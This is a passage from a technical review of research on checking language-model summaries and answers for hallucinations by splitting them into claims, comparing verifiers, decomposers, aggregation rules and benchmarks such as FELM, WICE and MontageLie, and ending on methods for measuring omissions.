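| CLAIMDECOMP | GPT-4o-mini | 58.43 | 59.37 | 58.19 | 58.06 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.87 | 56.11 | 50.98 | 54.52 |
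| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.84 | 58.97 | 58.81 | 56.29 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.28 | 67.28 | 64.42 | 57.86 |
| BINGCHAT | AlignScore | 50.24 | 51.76 | 54.57 | 53.04 |
| BINGCHAT | MiniCheck | 52.23 | 56.94 | 50.48 | 50.69 |
| BINGCHAT | GPT-4o-mini | 54.59 | 54.20 | 55.91 | 49.64 |

With FactScore, the finest split, AlignScore improved on all four datasets, while MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini got worse on all of them. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and tends to harm strong ones.

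The harm is better established than the help. On WICE, AlignScore's rise from 54.80 to 56.87 comes from nine verdicts: it accepted one more supported statement and rejected eight more unsupported ones. That is well within sampling error. MiniCheck's fall from 80.01 to 71.11 is too large to be chance. After splitting, it accepted only 59 of the 111 supported statements instead of 81, and in return it rejected just five more of the 247 unsupported ones. (These counts follow from the published percentages. They add up to 358 statements, although the paper lists 382.)

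AlignScore's gains also depended on the decomposer. When GPT-4o-mini split the texts, AlignScore beat the whole-text check in 11 of 12 comparisons. When Hu and colleagues used the smaller Llama-3.1-8B instead, AlignScore beat it in only six, and its score on WICE with FactScore fell to 52.44. MiniCheck's loss on WICE was about the same with either decomposer. AlignScore never scored above 58% on any dataset, so it was not much better than chance even where splitting helped.

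On the 99 supported and 85 unsupported FELM answers in this test, GPT-4o-mini gained two points with VeriScore and lost more than seven with FactScore. Compared with the whole-text check, it made 10 more false alarms and 12 fewer misses with VeriScore, and 31 more false alarms and 14 fewer misses with FactScore. With so few answers, the gain is not evidence of an improvement, and the loss is suggestive but not conclusive.

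Hu and colleagues also report F1, which makes splitting look better on long texts. MiniCheck's F1 on FELM rose from 48 to about 68 with all three prompts, but a verifier that accepted every FELM answer would score 70. The gain came mostly from MiniCheck accepting more answers, and its balanced accuracy changed by at most about two points.

On BINGCHAT, balanced accuracy stayed stable even though the verifiers' decisions changed greatly. When FactScore split the answers, the share of supported answers that MiniCheck accepted rose from 23% to 87%, but the share of unsupported answers it rejected fell from 81% to 14%. GPT-4o-mini changed in the opposite direction, and its acceptance of supported answers fell from 84% to 17%. The harmonic mean used to combine claim scores may explain the difference. With 58 claims, one score very close to zero is enough to reject a text, but one score of 0.05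 is not, so the outcome depends on how extreme a verifier's scores are.

### How a split goes wrong

To see what splitting does to a text, Hu and colleagues read cases that the whole-text check got right and the split check got wrong. They found four types of error.

The decomposer can lose context. One text stated that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron's comments on Islam. The extracted claims covered the visas and the deportations but not the reason, so a verifier given only those claims could not have detected a false reason.

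Splitting a text can also make a claim ambiguous. A sentence about Robert Koch's discovery of the bacterium that causes tuberculosis produced the claim "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which does not name the bacterium. A search for evidence on that claim could easily return the wrong article.

Over-splitting produces claims that are redundant or not worth checking. The decomposer extracted "I am an AI language model" from ChatGPT's answer about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, along with one claim that the aircraft's problems included delays and another that they included budget constraints. Each extra claim adds a chance of a false alarm. Trivial claims that pass easily can also raise the harmonic mean and help a false claim elsewhere in the text pass.

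Finally, the decomposer can change a text's meaning. One text credited Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal, two figures from Philippine history, with founding the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The decomposer turned this into four claims that the men had *not* founded these institutions. A verifier that correctly accepts all four claims will pass a false text.

Hu and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for these errors in all four datasets. On a sample of 100 splits, it agreed with human checkers 83% of the time. FactScore over-split much more often, and VeriScore more often left out context. The four error types come from cases where splitting made the check worse, so they do not show how often splitting exposed an error that the whole-text check had missed.

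In a further test, a model received the diagnosis of its errors and revised the split. With GPT-4o-mini as verifier, this helped FactScore most, raising its balanced accuracy from 57.86 to 66.95 on FELM and from 49.93 to 56.72 on BINGCHAT. In the other four comparisons, the gain was about a point or less. All six revised splits beat the whole-text check, by 0.1 to 3.0 points. But the prompt also let the model answer that a text needed no splitting, so some of the gain may come from leaving texts whole. Hu and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

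### Easier claims and added noise

Their explanation for the mixed results is a trade-off. Let A(k) be a verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, which they approximate by length or number of claims. The original text has complexity k₀, and the claims have a lower average complexity k_d. A search for evidence on the whole text goes wrong with probability e_r. Splitting requires several searches, at least one of which goes wrong with probability E_r, and the split itself introduces an error with probability E_d. The accuracies are then

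whole-text check: A(k₀) × (1 − e_r)

split check: A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r)

Splitting a text helps if the gain from checking easier claims outweighs the noise that splitting adds. The gain is smaller for a strong verifier, because its accuracy falls more slowly as texts become more complex.

The same split can help one verifier and harm another. Suppose, for illustration, that a search goes wrong 5% of the time and the decomposer distorts 5% of texts. If a text is split into four claims, all four searches succeed 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and 77% of texts get through both splitting and searching without error (0.95⁵). An unsplit text needs only one search, which succeeds 95% of the time.

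| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole text, without noise | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the easier claims, without noise | 85% | 95% |
| Whole-text check, with noise | 57.0% | 85.5% |
| Split check, with noise | 65.8% | 73.5% |

Splitting the text raises the weak verifier's accuracy by about nine points and lowers the strong one's by twelve. With this much noise, splitting cannot help a verifier that judges more than 81% of whole texts correctly, even if it judges every claim correctly.

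The formula is heavily simplified. It counts every text affected by noise as misjudged, although some errors in the evidence would not change the verdict. It also includes the verifier's accuracy on a claim only once, whereas a verifier that judges four claims can make a mistake on each one.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea by changing the length of the texts. They first lengthened the WICE statements by adding the sentences that came before them on Wikipedia. Splitting had lowered MiniCheck's score by three to nine points on the short statements, but it raised the score by 0.1 to 1.0 points on the lengthened ones. This is weak support, because the gains are tiny and the researchers kept the original labels, so a text still counted as supported even if one of the added sentences was not. The unchanged labels may partly explain why the whole-text score fell from 80.01 to 55.52.

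They then cut the FELM answers into shorter pieces. All three prompts lowered MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on these pieces by one to three points, whereas two of the three had raised it by about two points on the full answers.

In the third and most informative experiment, Hu and colleagues assembled 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from the labelled sentences in BINGCHAT, and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. For one-sentence texts, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Comparing different splits of the same texts is fair because the labels do not change. The best number of claims was usually no higher than the number of sentences,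 which is consistent with George and Stuhlmüller's shortcut of treating each sentence as one claim.

The rise and fall fit the trade-off, but Hu and colleagues never measured E_d and E_r separately. The decline could come from bad searches, bad splits, the verifier's mistakes or the aggregation rule. Akhter and colleagues emphasise the evidence more, and hypothesise that splitting helps only when each claim has evidence matched to it and a reliable verdict. Both accounts lead to remedies that adapt the split or the evidence to the verifier.

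### When the source is supplied

A verifier that checks a summary against its source doesn't need to search the web, which removes part of the noise. In the invented example, removing the searches would raise the weak verifier from 60% to 81% and leave the strong one at 90%.

An earlier study, *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), tested splitting under such conditions. It introduced the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, which then had ten datasets, and supplied the document for every item. Most items are single sentences. The researchers split the items into facts, typically two to four each, and accepted an item only if the verifier accepted every fact.

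They also trained MiniCheck-FT5, a small verifier with 770 million parameters, which reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. For part of the training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a sentence depended on two separate statements, then versions that omitted one of those statements. To label such pairs correctly, the small model had to detect when a single fact in a sentence lacked support. It therefore learned to do some of a decomposer's work internally, which may be why splitting did not help it.

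| Balanced accuracy (%) | All datasets, unsplit | All datasets, split | News summaries, unsplit | News summaries, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 66.7 | 70.1 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 65.9 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 65.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 69.1 | 51.1 | 62.4 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 64.6 | 54.3 | 61.7 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

(The last four are older specialised verifiers.)

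Tang and colleagues found no consistent gain from splitting and advised against it until it brought a clear benefit, since it multiplies the cost. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points but doubled the cost to $212. SummaC-CV, the least accurate verifier in the table, had the largest average drop, so weak verifiers do not necessarily benefit from splitting.

The effect of splitting differed between short and long items, which the averages don't show. The news summaries, from AggreFact-CNN, average 58 words, while the other datasets average 11 to 29. On the news summaries, three of the older verifiers gained 7 to 13 points from splitting, which agrees with the trade-off Hu and colleagues later proposed. GPT-4 gained 3.4 points, but only about 56 of the summaries are unsupported, so its gain could be chance.

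Tang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge each sentence of a summary separately in a single reply. On summaries of interviews and council meetings, this worked as well as checking the sentences one at a time (72.3% against 71.4%, and 79.7% against 79.9%) and cost less than half as much. ChatGPT, by contrast, had done much better on HaluEval with a separate prompt for each claim.

In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) tested a weak verifier, with 435 million parameters, on news summaries. When given a whole summary and the whole article, the verifier caught 52% of the hallucinated summaries, and 83% of its flags were correct. When the researchers split the summaries into claims and compared each claim with article passages of five different lengths, it caught at least 96%, but only 58% to 64% of its flags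 were correct. Their aggregation rule flags a whole summary if the evidence against any one claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the change came from splitting the summary and how much from dividing up the article.

### Tests with stronger models

Splitting did help stronger models in two tests from 2025 and 2026, though mostly by small amounts. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) told models to split a text into claims, find evidence in the source for or against each one, and accept the text only if the source supported every claim, all within a single reply. They compared this with a prompt that asked for a verdict without explaining how to reach it.

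With the instructions, accuracy averaged over three datasets rose by 5.7 points for QwQ-32B, 5.2 for DeepSeek-R1, 3.1 for o4-mini and 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, and the two that were most accurate without the instructions gained the least. Four models without such training gained less on average. On dialogue summaries, the kind of text closest to Elicit's, these four did worse by 0.4 to 7.2 points, while the reasoning models improved by 1.4 to 9.6. These differences reflect both splitting the text and searching the source for evidence, and the searching might help even without splitting.

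Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested newer models. Each model either listed an answer's claims and checked each against a reference, or judged the whole answer by a rubric. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are mostly common misconceptions, listing the claims raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 94.5% to 97.5%. The model did better on twelve questions and worse on none. Gemini Flash Lite gained about as much, but the differences for Claude Opus 4.6 (half a point) and GPT-4.1 (one point) were not significant. The task was easy because every supported answer was an exact copy of the reference.

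On ASQA, a set of questions with several correct answers, listing the claims lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 points for all four models. ASQA's labels penalise an answer for leaving out part of the reference, and a list of the answer's claims does not show what is missing. This result is weak evidence about hallucination, since a summary can leave things out and still be faithful to its source. When Zhang relabelled 60 items from three datasets by a standard closer to factual correctness, listing the claims improved the score by only one or two items for each of the three models tested.

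In both studies, the model judged all the claims in one reply, so it could see the whole text while it judged each part. Neither study tested whether a strong reasoning model would do better if it judged each claim in a separate prompt, as George and Stuhlmüller had GPT-4 do in 2023.

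## Fitting claims and evidence to the verifier

Three studies have examined when splitting a text into claims helps. Akhter and colleagues varied the evidence shown with each claim, and Lu and colleagues varied the size of the claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* describes a decomposer trained using the verdicts its claims led to.

### Evidence selected for each claim

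Akhter and colleagues started from rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, and kept those long enough to contain several facts. GPT-3.5 split these into claims using the FactScore prompt, and the results were checked manually. This gave 399 rumours with 1,169 claims. The evidence came from news articles published within two days of each event, so no verdict could rest on facts that emerged later. Three doctoral students labelled each claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

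One rumour was that a Germanwings Airbus carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. It contains four claims, about the crash, the number of people, the place and the route. The full evidence is five paragraphs of news reports that mostly repeat one another. For the number of people, the annotators picked out one sentence, which lists 144 passengers and six crew. That makes 150 people, so the claim is false. The rumour as a whole still counts as true, because the researchers considered the number a minor error in an early report.

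The weakest-link rule would reject that rumour. Akhter and colleagues instead had a model, Qwen3-14B, read all the claims and evidence in one prompt and weigh the claims by importance. The prompt either repeated the full evidence after each claim or gave only the selected sentences there. The model received the correct label for every claim in some runs and no labels in others. Removing the unverified rumours left 274.

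| What the model received | Macro-F1 (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rumour, full evidence | 56.4 | 60.7 |
| Claims with correct labels, full evidence repeated | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| Claims with correct labels, selected evidence | 62.7 | 65.6 |
| Claims without labels, full evidence repeated | 58.1 | 62.6 |
| Claims without labels, selected evidence | 54.9 | 62.2 |

(Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true and for false rumours.)

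When the model had the correct labels, selected evidence clearly improved both scores, while repeated evidence made little difference. With those labels, the model had little left to decide except how much each claim mattered. Without them, selected evidence did no better than repeated evidence, and its macro-F1 was lower than that of the whole-text check. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only if each claim comes with its own evidence, but their experiment shows a benefit from selected evidence only when the model also had the correct labels.

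The selected evidence was also unusually good, because the annotators chose it to justify a verdict they had already reached, whereas a search program has to choose sentences before anyone knows the verdict.

Two other datasets had neither selected evidence nor labels for the separate claims, so the researchers could test only repeated evidence on them. On 1,181 statements from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and supplies six to ten sources per statement, splitting lowered macro-F1 from 75.5% to 68.8%. On 163 statements from COVID-Fact, the difference was about one point and not significant. Part of the loss on MMM-Fact may come from repeating that many sources after every claim, which makes the prompts long, because the researchers cut off anything beyond 40,960 tokens.

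Selecting less text is not always better either. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports that, in answers that cite their sources, the best passage size depends on how much text the claim rests on. Ought's quotation about "rich kids" was too short for the claim it had to support.

### Wrong labels and abstentions

In practice, a model has to supply the labels. Akhter and colleagues tried Qwen3-14B and a graph neural network, a smaller model trained on the connections between tweets and articles. Neither was accurate, with macro-F1 scores over the three labels of 57% and 46%, respectively.

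| Balanced accuracy for whole rumours (%) | Selected evidence | Repeated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 65.6 | 61.2 |
| Labels from Qwen3-14B | 64.3 | 44.1 |
| Labels from the graph network | 59.6 | 44.0 |

The model could apparently override many wrong labels when given selected evidence, but it did worse than guessing when given repeated evidence. These figures are very imprecise. Going by the published percentages, the test set for predicted labels has only 55 rumours labelled true or false, and 16 of those are false, so one verdict on a false rumour changes the balanced accuracy by three points.

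A wrong label can do more harm than an abstention. If a claim is marked "unverified", whoever combines the labels can still use the evidence and the other claims. A mistaken "false" points towards the wrong verdict, and under the weakest-link rule it decides the verdict by itself. Qwen3-14B called 24% of the claims false, and only 28% of those labels were correct. If its labels were independent, 56% of rumours with three claims would have at least one "false" (1 − 0.76³). The graph network called only 5% of claims false, so the same calculation gives about 15% of such rumours. It abstained on 35% of claims, compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B.

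Akhter and colleagues think this caution explains why the graph network's labels, though less accurate, led to almost the same macro-F1 for whole rumours when the evidence was selected (58.4% against 59.6%). The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. The more cautious model still came second, its results varied widely between runs, and it recognised only 4% of the false claims. The published figures also conflict, because the precision and recall for false claims imply that the test set contains 51 of them, while the label percentages imply 21.

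When checking summaries, a verifier needs a separate outcome for claims it is unsure about, because a faithfulness check would treat "unverified" as just another flag. Abstaining could help if the program passed those claims on to a person or a stronger model.

### The best claim size for a verifier

Lu and colleagues measure the amount of information in a claim by its atomicity:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts)

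A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2. Claims at −1 are partly trivial, such as "String exists" in an article about a collection of poems called *The String*. To get claims of every size, the researchers started with biographies written by ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity AI, which people had already split into single facts. They repeatedly merged these facts in pairs and labelled each merged claim by the weakest-link rule.

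They then measured how confident various verifiers were at each size. Confidence is the gap between the probabilities that a verifier gives to the two possible answers:

Conf(c) = |P(True | c) − P(False | c)|

This measure needs no correct labels, and its correlation with accuracy across the tests was 0.88. Llama-3-8B was most confident about single facts when it had retrieved passages, but about claims with four facts when it had no evidence. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned for this kind of check, also did best with four facts, even though it had retrieved passages. The best number of facts per claim therefore depends on both the model and the evidence.

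Lu and colleagues measured these peaks but did not establish their cause. The trade-off between easier claims and lost context probably contributes. Training may matter too, since a verifier may have seen few claims of a given size.

To find the right size automatically, Lu and colleagues trained a small network, with 4.73 million parameters, to decide whether a claim should be split in two or left alone. A larger model does the splitting, and the network then makes the same decision about each part, until it leaves every claim as it is. The reward for a split is

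reward = average confidence in the two parts − confidence in the original claim

Suppose a verifier gives a claim a 70% probability of being true, so its confidence is 0.4. The claim is then split into two parts, which the verifier gives probabilities of 95% and 15%. Its confidence in them is 0.9 and 0.7. The average is 0.8, so the reward is the increase of 0.4.

In one example, a two-sentence text covers the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini's retirement, her work in fashion and fragrance design, and her foundation. The FactScore prompt produced eight claims. The network, trained for a verifier that does best with four facts, produced two, one for each sentence.

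On claims with two or four facts, the trained network raised confidence by an average of 0.07 compared with four fixed prompts. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on the claims from Perplexity AI. On the ChatGPT claims, it fell by about 0.11, averaged over both claim sizes and three ways of prompting the verifier. Lu and colleagues' table shows this loss, though they describe the effect as a negligible improvement. On four-fact ChatGPT claims with retrieved passages, accuracy was 0.65 with the trained network and between 0.81 and 0.89 with the fixed prompts.

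The two sets probably gave opposite results because they contain different shares of false claims. Several of the fixed prompts score exactly 0.835 on the four-fact ChatGPT claims and 0.392 on those from Perplexity AI. A verifier that rejected everything would get these scores if 83.5% and 39.2% of the claims were false. A network that makes the verifier accept more claims would then gain accuracy on one set and lose it on the other, without making the verifier better at judging claims.

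The reward doesn't prevent this, because a confident wrong verdict gets the same reward as a confident right one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that confidence on the ChatGPT claims rose without a matching gain in accuracy, and they attribute this to the limits of the verifier. This is a serious restriction for a weak base node, because its confidence is the only signal the network learns from.

A simpler option is to set the claim size by the kind of text. Under the instructions in *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical answers, a list of three side effects in consumer health advice becomes three claims. In descriptions of clinical cases, each sentence generally stays whole, even when it contains a chain of cause and effect.

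### Training a decomposer on correct verdicts

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains the decomposer itself, whereas the network of Lu and colleagues only controls when to split. The decomposer, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, learns to write claims that suit MiniCheck-7B. For each sentence, it picks out the checkable part, rewrites it to make sense alone, notes relations such as cause or time, and then lists the claims.

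Training had two stages. The decomposer first learned to imitate 13,700 examples written by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. It then practised on 2,300 texts with known labels, writing eight versions of the claims for each one. Training reinforced the versions that earned more than the group's average reward. One part of the reward was for correct formatting, another for the quality of the claims according to a 70-billion-parameter judge, and the third for the verdict:

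verdict reward = 1 − (p̄ − ℓ)²

Here p̄ is the geometric mean of the verifier's scores for the claims, and ℓ is 1 if the text is supported and 0 if it is not. Suppose a sentence is unsupported because of one detail. If the verifier scores the whole sentence 0.60, the reward is 0.64. Splitting the sentence into two claims that score 0.95 and 0.10 lowers p̄ to 0.31 and raises the reward to about 0.90. Unlike the reward used by Lu and colleagues, this one penalises confident mistakes, but it requires correct labels.

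The researchers tested the decomposer on four sets of claims from biographies and on the chatbot answers in FELM and BINGCHAT.

| Decomposer | Claims per text | Average balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, FactScore prompt | 22.92 | 64.31 |
| Network of Lu and colleagues with Llama-3-70B | 1.66 | 64.67 |
| Mistral-7B, trained to imitate GPT-4 | 6.70 | 66.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new prompt only | 7.75 | 68.52 |
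| Llama-3.1-8B, VeriScore prompt | 8.33 | 69.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, new prompt only | 8.20 | 69.81 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, new prompt only | 8.71 | 70.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new prompt and training | 8.14 | 71.37 |

The trained model has the best average, ahead of a model fifty times its size, but the lead is small. Its 1.8-point lead over the VeriScore prompt could be chance, because each average has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. The three models that used only the new prompt have identical scores on FELM and BINGCHAT, to two decimal places. This looks like a copying mistake, and correcting it could change their averages.

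The training texts came from the same collection of biographies as four of the six test sets. On those four, the trained decomposer averages 79.1%, compared with 76.4% for the VeriScore prompt. On the other two, FELM and BINGCHAT, both average about 56%. The comparison does not include a whole-text check, but in the similar set-up of Hu and colleagues, MiniCheck-7B scored 56.8% on FELM and 52.2% on BINGCHAT with unsplit answers, against 56.4% and 55.5% with the trained decomposer. So even a decomposer trained for this verifier brought no gain on FELM and at most a modest one on BINGCHAT.

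Without the imitation stage and the quality reward, the decomposer learned to split less. On one set of biographies, it wrote 1.5 claims per text instead of 2.0, and macro-F1 rose from 67.5% to 72.7%. On FELM, however, macro-F1 fell from 68.6% to 64.9%. Adding both raised the FELM score to 67.2%, still slightly below the untrained model's. *DecomposeRL* (2026) also rewards a decomposer for its effect on the verdict, and criticises methods that only imitate reference splits for not measuring whether a split helps the verifier.

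Training the decomposer also helped with ClearCheck-8B, a verifier that wasn't used in the training. The trained decomposer averaged 66.4% over the six sets, compared with 62.1% for the untrained one. This 4.3-point gain is larger than the 2.9 points with MiniCheck-7B, which suggests that much of the benefit came from clearer claims rather than a close fit to one verifier.

The network of Lu and colleagues scores low partly because it accepts most answers. On BINGCHAT, it accepted 94% of supported answers but caught only 8% of unsupported ones. With the trained decomposer, the figures were 61% and 50%. The network kept its original verifier, Llama-3-8B, instead of MiniCheck-7B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decomposers. Still, the network split long answers into fewer than two claims on average, which leaves most errors surrounded by correct statements.

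The researchers give three examples of misses that remained after training:

- A sentence said that Frederick Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons and received three high honours there. The decomposer left it whole, and the verifier accepted it on evidence that he was a Fellow of the college and had received three honours.
- A sentence described the footballer Mauro Icardi as on loan "from Ligue 1 club Paris Saint-Germain and the Argentina national team". The decomposer produced the claim that he was on loan from the national team, which is impossible in football, and the verifier accepted it.
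- The verifier accepted that the baseball pitcher Eric Hacker was a free agent as of March 2023, on evidence about earlier periods.

The researchers attribute the second miss to the verifier's lack of general knowledge. But the original sentence was probably a clumsy way of saying that Icardi also plays for Argentina, so the decomposer may also have gotten its meaning wrong. In the third miss, the claim was clear and the problem was in the evidence and the verdict, so a better split would not have prevented it.

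### Claims that need several passages

Some claims have no single passage that settles them. A source saying that a chemist first made aspirin in 1897 supports the claim that aspirin is over a century old, but only with some arithmetic. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) handles such claims separately. GPT-4o splits a summary into roughly sentence-length claims and sorts them by whether the source directly supports or refutes them. Two small verifiers judge the claims that it does. For the others, GPT-4o gathers relevant facts, writes out a numbered chain of reasoning and checks it step by step.

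On five datasets from LLM-AggreFact, HalluTree averaged a balanced accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for GPT-4o alone and 76.1% for MiniCheck-7B, which judges each text whole. HalluTree had the top score on WICE, where 58% of the claims needed inference, but it led MiniCheck-7B by only 0.7 points on 358 items. Its average across the five datasets fell to 67.2% when Oomen and colleagues sent every claim to the small verifiers, and to 72.6% when they sent every claim through the reasoning step.

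Sorting the claims may already do part of the checking. Claims that the source neither supports nor refutes go to the reasoning step, and many of them are unsupported. In the paper's example, a summary says that SriLankan Airlines operates an all-Airbus fleet, but the source has no information on the fleet's make-up. To reject the claim, GPT-4o only had to notice that the evidence was missing.

### What a weak verifier still depends on

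In all of these systems, the verifier relies on people or models more capable than itself to prepare its input. Human annotators selected the evidence for Qwen3-14B. A 70-billion-parameter model split the claims for the 8-billion-parameter verifier of Lu and colleagues. The trained decomposer is small, but it learned from a 405-billion-parameter model and from texts with known labels. HalluTree's small verifiers receive only the claims that GPT-4o classified as suitable for them.

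For a weak base node, part of the difficulty therefore moves from judging a claim to splitting the text and finding the evidence. Comparing "148 people" with a sentence about 144 passengers and six crew is easy, but finding that sentence among several news reports and deciding that the number should be a separate claim takes more understanding of the whole. When the source is much longer than an abstract, a weak overseer has to rely on a stronger model to choose what it sees, much as Ought's judges relied on their experts.

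## Errors that checks of single claims miss

Even with well-chosen evidence and a verifier that makes no mistakes, a claim-by-claim check can pass a misleading text. Suppose an invented source reads:

> Medication errors on the ward doubled in March, when a new computer system went live. In April the manager introduced a 20-minute nap on night shifts. The head nurse, who had announced her retirement in January, left in May.

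A model turns this into a shorter account:

> The manager introduced a 20-minute nap on night shifts. Medication errors on the ward doubled. The head nurse left.

A decomposer would list three claims, and the source supports all three, so the text passes under any aggregation rule. But many readers will conclude from the order of the sentences that the naps caused the errors, and perhaps that the head nurse left because of the errors. None of the three claims includes these causal links. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes more generally that splitting a text may preserve its truth but not what it implies.

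### True statements in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark of such texts called MontageLie. They started from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, which average 259 words and cover sources of about 4,200 words. They made the misleading versions in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini broke a correct summary into a chronological list of events.
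2. A program shuffled the list by a controlled amount.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new text one event at a time. Each prompt told it that the next event had happened after everything written so far.

The amount of shuffling is the share of pairs of events that end up in the wrong order:

shuffle degree = pairs in the wrong order / (n(n − 1)/2)

Ten events form 45 pairs. The "easy" versions reverse the order of 36 to 40 pairs. The "extreme" versions reverse only three to six, so they are the hardest to tell from the original. Two people inspected 200 of the shuffled texts and found that, at every difficulty level, at least 96% had a different meaning from the original and at least 98% kept the events themselves intact.

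The table gives the chance, in percent, that a checker scores a correct summary above a shuffled one, so 50 is guessing.

| Checker | Unit it judges | Easy | Extreme | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore with GPT-4o-mini | single facts | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | whole text | 65.80 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
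| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | facts and their order | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FactScore did no better than guessing, while the same model reading the whole text did 14 points better. The whole-text scores were still poor, perhaps partly because the prompt defined a consistent text as one that contains only statements the source entails, without mentioning order. By that definition, a shuffled text is arguably consistent. The models also had to answer with only a score from 1 to 5, so they could not work through the sequence of events first.

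DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. A model sorts the facts in a text into events and descriptions and checks each one against the source. It then arranges the supported events twice, once in the order they happened according to the source and once in the order implied by the text. The score is

α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

where E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, O is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two orders, and α is the share of facts that are events. In the account of the ward, all the facts are events and the source supports them, but one of the three pairs is in the wrong order. DoveScore would therefore give it 0.67, where a plain share of supported facts gives 1.

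With perfect components, DoveScore would separate the easy versions almost completely. If 80% of a text's facts are events and 85% of the pairs are reversed, the text scores 0.32, compared with 1 for the correct summary. The actual result was 69%, so the components often fail, and Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs work. That step is also no longer a small task, because the model has to read the whole text and the whole source to put the events in order. DoveScore beat simply asking GPT-4o-mini about the whole text by one point.

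Under the formula, swapping two neighbouring events out of ten reverses only one of the 45 pairs and lowers the score by about 2% at most, even if one event caused the other. A false connective does not lower the score at all. "Medication errors doubled in March, so the manager introduced a nap in April" puts the events in the right order, but the source does not give the manager's reason.

Adding claims about relations would deal with both cases. The verifier would reject "Errors doubled after the manager introduced the nap", and under the weakest-link rule that one rejection is enough to reject the whole text. The verifier would need only the two events and the passages about them, so the task stays small. Some decomposers already produce such claims. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a prompt that has the model restore omitted temporal, causal and comparative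 relations. *TriQua* (2026) attaches qualifiers such as cause and sequence to each fact, and has a model check separately that they are attached to the right fact.

This works best for relations that the text states. When the text only implies a cause, someone has to read all of it and guess what a reader will infer. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported the same problem in debates between people, where a dishonest debater could make only correct claims that together implied something misleading. They added a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything said in that round. The judge then has to weigh several claims together, though still not the entire argument.

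These errors also occur without any intent to mislead. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a patient's record that said diabetes medication was increased "due to worsening control". According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the initial dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A verifier can catch this error if the decomposer keeps "due to worsening control" in the claim, but not if the claim says only that the dose increased. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, which covers calls about heart attack patients, two of 31 summaries listed events in the wrong order.

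### Missing findings

A summary of the nap study could say only that nurses under 40 who napped reacted faster. The abstract supports this, but a manager whose nurses are mostly over 40 needs to know that the older group did not benefit. A list of the summary's claims will not include that result, so checking each claim will not reveal the omission. People are also bad at noticing such gaps. Ought's judges, for example, were bad at noticing when part of an argument had no evidence.

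Omissions may be more common than hallucinations in practice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient charts. They reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations.

To catch omissions, a checker can split the source into facts and ask whether the summary covers each one. The share of facts covered is called recall. Each judgement is as small as checking a single claim. But a summary has to leave out most of its source, so the checker also needs to know which facts matter.

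Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. They combine the ratings into an importance weight and calculate

weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all the facts

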